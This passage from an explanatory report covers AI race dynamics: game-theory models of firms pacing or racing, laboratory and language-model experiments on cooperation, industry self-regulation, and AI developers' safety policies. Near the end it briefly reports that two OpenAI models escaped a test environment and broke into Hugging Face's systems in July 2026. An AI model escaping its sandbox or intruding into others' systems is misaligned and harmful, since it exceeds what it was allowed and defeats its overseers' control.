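Firms may also need others to see their restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, a firm that stops relies on its rival to notice and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before the rival finds out. News arrives at rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*. Until then, the firm that stopped falls further behind, and the rival's progress keeps endangering both. A firm that hears nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

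In their example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of *α* = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of *β* = 0.25. The discount rate *r* is 0.1 and the hazard rate *λ* is a constant 1. With time measured in years, the discount rate is 10% a year and the race ends in disaster after one year on average. Each firm's business is worth 10 years of current profit if both stop immediately, but only 1.18 years if both race forever. If each firm could see perfectly what the other was doing, both would stop at once.

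Now suppose that one firm stops and its rival keeps racing until it hears. Stopping is worth 0.74 years of profit if the news never arrives and almost 10 if it arrives at once. It is worth as much as racing forever when the news rate is

*rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

If news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, but a firm that expects its rival to race has no reason to stop first.

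The required news rate is low because the firms have so much to lose. At a rate of 1/15, the news reaches the rival before a disaster only one time in 16, yet stopping is as good as racing. A higher hazard lowers the required rate further. Firms need faster news if they are less patient or if progress is more profitable.

Above 1/15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example, but each would like the other to stop first. The second firm to stop can keep advancing until it learns that the first has stopped, which gives it a lasting advantage. When news travels fast, that advantage is worth about 7.5 years of profit for each year of average delay in the news. Each year that both firms hold out costs each of them about that much profit, so neither gains by holding out much longer than the average delay.

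Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. When the news rate is above a second, higher threshold, firms overshoot the upper limit under perfect observation by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay. In the example, their formula gives a threshold of about 18, which corresponds to an average delay of about 20 days. The proof covers only news faster than that, but firms may also stop quickly when news is slower.

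### When the rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even after hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt as a chance that the rival is irrational and never stops, which is also how a company would behave if it considered the danger negligible. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, so odds of 0.09 mean about an 8% chance that it is.

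Firms can stop racing together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. When firms learn sooner what their rivals are doing, stopping first is less risky. But a firm is also more tempted to break an agreement to stop together, because it can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and it will not have to wait long for that proof.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example with trust odds of 0.09. The values are in years of current profit.

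| News rate | Stop at an agreed moment | Race until there is proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| **1** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **3** | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

Firms can cooperate when the news rate is below about 0.43 or above about 1.79, but not in between. At a rate of 0.3, stopping at the agreed moment is better than waiting for proof, so firms can stop together. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race would not stop first. At a rate of 1, each firm would rather wait for proof, so the agreement fails, and news is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. Both firms therefore race in every equilibrium. At a rate of 3, stopping first is better than racing forever, so cooperation is possible again.

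More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust when the news rate is low enough for an agreed stop to require less trust than stopping first:

- **Low trust:** firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- **Medium trust:** they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **High trust:** stopping first is worthwhile if the rival is likely to hold out, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

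At higher news rates the medium zone disappears, as in the second and third rows of the table.

The cooperation that fast news restores can be fragile. With odds of 0.09 and a news rate of 3, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most 66%. With even odds, the upper bound is about 0.5%.

Firms also need less trust in each other when the danger is greater. At a news rate of 0.3 and a hazard rate of 1, they can agree to stop together if each sees at least a 7% chance that the other is rational. If the hazard rate were 0.6, they would need at least a 37% chance, because racing would be less disastrous and stopping alone would be a greater sacrifice.

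### Models that stay in the laboratory

A firm that intends to break an agreement has a reason to hide its progress. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a new model stays hidden for a fixed time *L* before the firm deploys it. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once deployed.

Suppose two firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices nothing until the first faster model comes out. The rival then races too, but its faster models take a further time *L* to reach the market. During that time the cheater earns extra profit, and it keeps a permanent lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed at which safety knowledge advances.

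We can find the longest lag that the firms can tolerate in the earlier example, where *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the safety line. Before the rival responds, the value of the cheater's profits falls at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. These terms are the discount rate, the cheater's progress, the pacing rival's progress and the hazard. Once the rival races too, its progress counts at the full rate of 1 and the total rises to 2.9. Measured from the first faster deployment, cheating is worth

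(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

This value rises from 0.345 with no lag, the same as in an open race, to 0.417 with an endless lag. It equals the value of pacing, 0.400, when e^(−2.4*L*) is about 0.232, or *L* ≈ 0.61. If firms discount the future at 10% a year, one unit of time is 30 years, so they could pace despite a lag of up to about 18 years.

This makes secrecy look almost harmless, but the answer depends heavily on the hazard.

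| Constant hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | In years |
|---|---|---|
| **0.51** | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| **0.55** | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 | 5.9 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 | 18 |
| **1 or more** | Any | Any |

When the hazard is below 0.5, firms cannot sustain pacing even with a very short lag. Just above 0.5, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so a few months of secrecy are enough to make cheating worthwhile. At 1 or more, a firm would not leave the safety line even if its rival never found out. The lags in years also shrink if firms are less patient, and at a discount rate of 30% a year they would all be a third as long.

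A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing by both firms is a Nash equilibrium at every lag. The calculation assumes that hidden models are useless to their owner. A firm that used them to speed up its own research would build a larger lead in the same time, so the longest lag that allows pacing would be shorter.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest embedding outside evaluators, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), in the companies. A disclosure law could likewise shorten the lag before rivals learn of a firm's progress.

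### When publicity makes a race more dangerous

Revealing capabilities does not always help. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to contests in which the better-performing team can lose. Two countries race to build a dangerous military technology. As in the original model, performance is capability minus safety. A parameter *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 0, each side wins half the time whatever it does. As *m* grows, performance matters more, until even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

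Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither country knows either one's capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. Knowing neither capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own, because a country that does not know whether it is weak has less reason to gamble.

Revealing rivals' positions can weaken or intensify competition, depending on the gap between them. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker side has little hope of catching up and the stronger side can be careful without losing its lead. If they learn they are close, they cut safety sharply, because a small gain in performance could decide the race.

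Either effect can dominate in the limiting case, where the better performer always wins. The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to *µ*.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each side knows its own | Both sides know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***µ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| ***µ* = 5** | 0% | 3% | 10% |

When *µ* is 5, capability matters much more than corner-cutting. If each side knows only its own capability, the main danger is that both are weak, which is rare. If each side also knows the other's capability, the danger is that the two are close, which is more common because it can happen at any level of capability. Making capabilities public therefore raises the risk when *µ* is 5, although it lowers the risk when *µ* is 1.

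Whether publicity makes a race safer also depends on how decisive the race is, which *m* measures. In an illustration with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publicity is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. In less decisive races, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. A country that knows only its own weakness responds less, because it expects to be well behind and a small change in the odds matters less to it.

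Emery-Xu and colleagues support the argument with Cold War examples. In 1957, Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without proving it. American officials believed they were far behind and quickly expanded their own programme. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the real gap might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, however, intensified a race by proving that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close contest. The United States sped up its satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

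These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. They show countries speeding up or holding back, but provide little evidence about how much safety each gave up. A satellite launch and a secret weapons programme also differed in many other ways.

The model also takes what each side knows as given, although countries and firms choose what to reveal. Secrecy also does not remove the incentive to free-ride. In an extension, the loser's safety level also affects the risk of disaster, as when both sides run dangerous tests. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care. In the limiting case with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, when nobody knows any capability, the risk rises from 20% to 56% if both sides' safety counts equally.

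### Seeing effort, capability or harm

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can see a rival's capability, judge from it whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace, and respond. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each side chooses only once and cannot punish anyone, so information about capability only helps it judge how much it could gain by cutting corners. Making capabilities public is therefore more likely to help developers that expect to compete for a long time than developers close to a decisive finish.

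Capability can also be a poor guide to safety effort. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a rival with a performance of 0.6 might have a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.8, or a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.2. An agreement about safety effort would need evidence about the effort itself, but an agreement to pace would not, because a firm complies with it by keeping its capability at or below the safety line.

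Seeing rivals' safety effort helps most in repeated games with no known end, where firms can punish a rival that cuts its effort. It can also help firms that act in turn when the lowest effort determines everyone's safety (the weakest-link rule), but not when safety depends on the sum of their efforts.

The remaining stock of harm is often the easiest thing to observe, but it does not show which firm is responsible. In the two-stage game, firms that saw the stock did less early work and left more harm at the end. Seeing each other's effort as well would not have helped them, because a firm's best choice in the last stage depends only on how much harm remains. In a game without a last stage, seeing each other's effort would let firms punish the one responsible. Seeing the stock is still useful when large random shocks can change it, or when the first units of harm do the most damage.

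## What do people and AI models do when they play these games?

Economists test theories like these by paying people to play the games in a laboratory or online. The experimenter sets the payoffs, the number of rounds and what each player can see, then compares what people do with what purely self-interested players would do.

### Giving to a common pot

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common project and keep the rest. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group gained 0.6. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. Everyone knew the game would last ten rounds, so self-interested players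 would contribute nothing in any round.

The same players also played ten rounds in which they could punish one another. After seeing each member's contribution, a player could assign punishment points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. Self-interested players would not pay to punish in any round either.

The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, and others changed members every round.

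| | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing groups, no punishment** | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| **Fixed groups, no punishment** | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| **Changing groups, punishment** | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| **Fixed groups, punishment** | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions started well above zero and fell towards it, as they usually do in these games. In 12 earlier experiments that Fehr reviewed with Klaus Schmidt, players began by giving 40 to 60% of their tokens, and 73% of them gave nothing in the final round. With punishment, 82.5% of players in fixed groups gave everything in the last round, although theory predicts that nobody would give or punish. In these groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for that round.

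Fehr and Gächter think that many people will contribute if others do, but hate being exploited. If these people can't punish a free-rider, they can respond only by giving less, which also hurts the other contributors. The firms in the running model are in the same position, since their only threat is to cut their own safety. In two further sessions without punishment, Fehr and Gächter showed players each member's contribution instead of only the total, so players could see who was free-riding, but contributions stayed the same.

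The table shows contributions, not earnings. Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished player money, so groups gained less from it than the table suggests.

### Does the horizon matter as much as theory says?

Experimenters imitate a discount factor in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by continuing the game after each round with probability *δ*. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. Participants played the whole repeated game several times, so they could learn from experience.

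The table gives the percentage of players who would cooperate in the first round of one such game, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets an extra payoff equal to half the gain from mutual cooperation, and a player who cooperates with a cheater loses the same amount. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if *δ* is at least 1/3.

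| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10.5%** | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| **50%** | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| **89.5%** | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners barely react to the horizon, but experienced players react strongly. Even so, theory predicts more accurately when cooperation will fail than when it will succeed. Across all the experiments, 14% of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and only 49% did when it could be one under the folk theorems.

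One reason is that players don't know what their partner will do. The equilibrium threshold depends on the gain from cheating but not on the loss from cooperating with a cheater, yet people cooperate less when that loss is larger. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure this risk by how confident a player must be that its partner is using a trigger strategy, rather than never cooperating, for cooperation to be worthwhile.

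We can apply their formula to the two firms with a safety programme costing 150, for which the threshold discount factor is 0.75. At a discount factor of 0.8, a firm should start paying only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to pay too. At 0.9, a 25% chance is enough. In the experiments, cooperation was high only when players needed little confidence that the other player would cooperate, so firms just above the threshold would probably fail to cooperate.

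A known last round also affects cooperation, but less consistently than backward induction implies. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length and a fixed end, and people cooperated significantly more when the end was random. Lugovskyy and colleagues, whose work Dal Bó and Fréchette review, studied public-goods games, which are closer to a shared harm. They did not find higher contributions with a random end, but contributions fell further between the first round and the last when players knew when the game would end.

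Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They found that, contrary to backward induction, the details of the game significantly affect initial cooperation. People typically cooperate for a while and stop near the end, and they seem to anticipate this pattern. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The players' answers were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a fixed end.

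### Playing with unreliable information

In some experiments, errors in what players see reduce cooperation surprisingly little. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette gave each player a report of the partner's choice that was wrong 10% of the time, and let both players see both reports. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, cooperation in the first and last rounds did not differ significantly from cooperation with accurate reports. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer reverse each player's choice with a probability of one in eight. Their participants cooperated at least about as much as the survey's estimates predict for games without errors.

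In both experiments, the information was about a particular player. Aoyagi and Fréchette instead showed pairs a single noisy number that depended on both players' choices. Pairs cooperated less and earned less when the number was noisier.

An experiment that Embrey and others published in 2013 comes closer to the situation of firms that see only whether an incident has happened. Two partners each chose how much effort to put into a project and learned only whether it had succeeded. Many players began by cooperating, but far fewer pairs had both partners still cooperating in the last round, which is what we would expect if failures set off punishments. The players could also agree on a non-binding plan beforehand. With only two partners, a player who had worked hard knew whom to suspect after a failure, whereas a firm that shares a harm with three others wouldn't know which of them to suspect.

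### Disasters that hit the whole group

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether groups would pay to avoid a shared loss. Six students each received €40 and had ten rounds to put money into a common account. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost the remainder with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which the group knew from the start.

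If every member gave an equal share of the target, €20, each would keep €20. If nobody gave anything, each member would keep an expected €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. Groups facing a 10% risk were better off not trying, so their failures were not under-investment. The groups that failed at 90% did under-invest, though most missed the target only narrowly. Their members had no incentive to give less if that would make the group fail, but each could hope that someone else would make up the difference.

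These groups knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid the disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied whether groups knew this threshold. As Barrett's theory predicted, groups usually avoided the disaster when they knew it, and cooperation collapsed when they did not. AI developers are like the groups that did not know the threshold, because nobody can tell them how much safety work would be enough.

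### Two companies in a race

Unlike the experiments above, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a race, so a player who takes care can lose the lead. Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, which gave it an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

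Unsafe development also earned more points in each round, with the same payoffs as in Han and colleagues' model. Two Unsafe players earned 2 points each, and two Safe players earned 1 each. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. But at the end, a setback could wipe out all of the winner's points. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

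The risk was private, since a setback did not harm the loser of the race. The experiment therefore tests how competing for the lead affects safety, but provides no direct evidence about a shared harm.

The table gives a player's expected points if both players make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
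|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10% there is no dilemma, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, both players would gain a great deal if both played Safe. But always playing Safe is still not an equilibrium, because a rival could play Unsafe once, copy its opponent after that, and so finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize at little risk.

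Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria among four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and copying the opponent after starting with one or the other. When the risk of a setback is 10% or 60%, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe throughout. At 90%, they start Safe and then copy, so two such players stay Safe. A player who uses this strategy against a rival who always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind, never faces the setback, and earns about 17 points, compared with 7 for a player who chooses Unsafe from the start and ties.

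Theory therefore predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and none at 90%. Participants played Unsafe less often than predicted at 10% and 60%, and far more often at 90%. Domingos and Han's preregistered comparison found practically no difference between 60% and 90%. People who chose riskier gambles in an earlier task did not play Unsafe more often.

The higher rate at 10% is weaker evidence than it looks. Domingos and Han added that treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments were not significant.

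The opponent's last move did predict behaviour, although this finding comes from exploratory analysis. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Part of this association may reflect pairs that were reckless throughout. Domingos and Han had registered a form of regression that allows for such differences between pairs. With that regression, the estimate is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.057).

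The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose it again. In a simpler version that does not separate these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. A player's position also depends on earlier choices, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

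Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so the experiment cannot measure how much competition increases recklessness. It does suggest that a higher private risk may not be enough to make people careful while they are racing.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play this race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

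Players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns, and people produced all of them. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of these patterns, even though its average was similar to people's. All of Claude Opus 5's races fitted one of two patterns, and in both of them each side starts by playing Safe.

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12 to 15% of the time whatever the maximum risk, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the equilibrium at the two extremes, playing Unsafe in nearly every round at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall average suggests that it also played mostly Safe at 60%, where the equilibrium is Unsafe but two Safe players earn more than twice as much as two Unsafe players.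 Mutual Safe play may be easier for a model facing its own copy than for two rival firms, because the copy tends to make the same choice.

The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's next choice. The figure was similar for Claude Sonnet 5 (51%) but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players. A threat to retaliate would have little effect on a player that ignores its rival's moves.

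Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew. These races don't cleanly test the theory that more rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

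In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. When the instructions described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, the model instead chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal happens because reckless players are more likely to be in the lead.

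Such instructions mattered much more than position did. In the two-player race, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let an AI system make such decisions, the company's instructions would therefore largely determine how cautious the system was.

The models also may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Five of the seven models are small or low-cost versions, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

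### How far do the results carry over to firms?

The most obvious difference between these games and real AI development is the size of the stakes. In the race experiment, a participant who suffered a setback lost a few pounds and still received a £2 fee for taking part. It is hard to conclude from this that a company would disregard a 90% risk of losing everything. Comparisons between treatments are more informative than the level of risk-taking in any one treatment, because the stakes were equally small in all of them.

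Students and firms also have different motives, which affects some results more than others. Students who contribute early in a public-goods game with a fixed end, or who pay to punish a free-rider in the last round, give up money out of fairness or anger. Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to isolate such behaviour. A company's managers would have to justify the same expense to shareholders, so firms would probably contribute less than the students in these experiments.

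Cooperation in games with no known end looks more relevant to firms. Dal Bó and Fréchette find no robust evidence that altruism, patience, intelligence, risk aversion or training in economics systematically affects who cooperates when cooperation can be an equilibrium. People appear to cooperate mainly for future gain. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, players could make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not, and they cooperated less in the last round.

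However, the horizon had a large effect only on people who had already played the game several times, and AI developers are in their first race. They have more time and better advice than a student in a laboratory, but they cannot start again after learning how much harm a breakdown of cooperation does.

In all of these games, the players bear all the losses. The experiments can therefore measure how far people fall short of what would be best for the group, which corresponds to the industry optimum, but not how far safety would be below the efficient level if most of the damage fell on outsiders.

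## What have real industries and AI developers done?

Companies have faced shared harms with much higher stakes than those in laboratory experiments. American nuclear operators set up a programme to make their whole industry safer after a reactor accident in 1979, and American chemical firms did the same after a gas leak in 1984. The nuclear programme inspected its members and could put pressure on careless ones, while the chemical programme at first did neither.

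### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened at one company's plant, but the owners of other American reactors feared that the public and the government would turn against them too. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Rees presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

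The Price-Anderson Act also gave the owners a financial stake in one another's plants. If an accident caused more damage than a plant's own insurance covered, they all had to contribute. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and believes it led to INPO. But in 1979 each owner had to contribute at most $5 million per reactor, far less than it would have lost if a political backlash had closed one of its reactors.

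INPO sends experienced operators to inspect every plant. These inspectors see the safety work directly, so INPO does not have to infer carelessness from accidents, which are rare and hard to interpret. It grades each plant and privately shares the grades with the other companies' chief executives. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney reports that it is nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance without it. INPO can therefore put pressure on one company at a time, which the firms in the running model cannot do.

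Even so, INPO sometimes needed the government's help. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then condemned the owner's management in a letter, and the company's top executives left the following year.

Safety indicators improved a great deal. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Plants also ran more reliably, with output rising from 56% of the maximum in 1980 to 88% in 2000.

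It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises that the accident prompted more regulation and stricter enforcement. Operators also had a private reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown.

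The indicators may have missed some problems too. In the 1990s the watchdog group POGO complained that the NRC had not yet verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. Another 76 had still not been made, at 62 or more plants.

Unlike AI developers, most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies, and regulators set their prices to cover their costs. A nuclear operator could therefore spend more on safety without losing customers to a careless rival. INPO is good evidence that inspection can limit free-riding, but it provides little evidence about firms that are also racing for a lead.

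### Chemical firms make promises

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but share prices fell at other chemical firms too. Four years later, the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. But for years members assessed their own compliance, and the association did not send inspectors or expel firms that fell short.

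King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, compared members of the programme with non-members. They took the emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory's total with those of others of its size and industry. Between 1987 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a firm can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

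Later research found a more mixed record. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper, they estimated that membership reduced the frequency of accidents by about 69%.

The difference may come from who bears the harm. An explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas routine emissions mainly harm the neighbours. Firms that cooperate out of self-interest therefore have much more reason to prevent explosions than routine emissions. This is the gap between the industry optimum and the efficient level, although neither study set out to measure that gap.

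Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, used share prices to measure the damage to reputation. When one American chemical firm had an accident, other firms' shares also tended to fall, especially those of firms in similar lines of business. These spillovers shrank after Responsible Care began.

That was good for members but may not have been good for safety. If investors stop blaming a firm for its rivals' accidents, the firm has less to gain from making its rivals safer. Similarly, AI developers that filter their training data care less about the state of the web. The association later required its members to be certified by outside auditors.

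### AI policies that depend on rivals

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO's industry-wide inspections. Most of the leading developers have written their own safety policies, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. In three of the most prominent policies, some of the company's precautions depend on what its rivals do.

OpenAI included such a clause in the 2025 version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

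According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. It was still applying the 2025 version on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is less specific and warns only that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

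Anthropic went further and, in February 2026, replaced a policy that had committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

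This is the clearest sign so far that rivalry affects what AI companies promise. Anthropic's argument differs slightly from the free-riding argument, though. The company argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and a careful developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

The argument is stronger if only the leader's system is dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, than if each laboratory adds to the risk separately, as in Gan's. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so its old promise was never tested.

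OpenAI and Anthropic have made conditional safety promises that work in opposite directions. OpenAI's clause lets it do less on safety if a rival does less. Anthropic has additional commitments to follow its own recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic's approach is closer to what theorists recommend for a coordination problem because it gives rivals a reason to be careful, but it depends on Anthropic being able to tell what they are doing.

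Executives have made similar offers in person. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. At Davos that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if China could not buy advanced chips, the pace of development would be a question for him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. These remarks are weaker evidence than the policies. The conditions might never be met, so an executive who did not intend to slow down could say the same thing.

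### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, if that proves necessary, but it does not ask for a pause. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324 signatures.

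The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signers did not all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it helped create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

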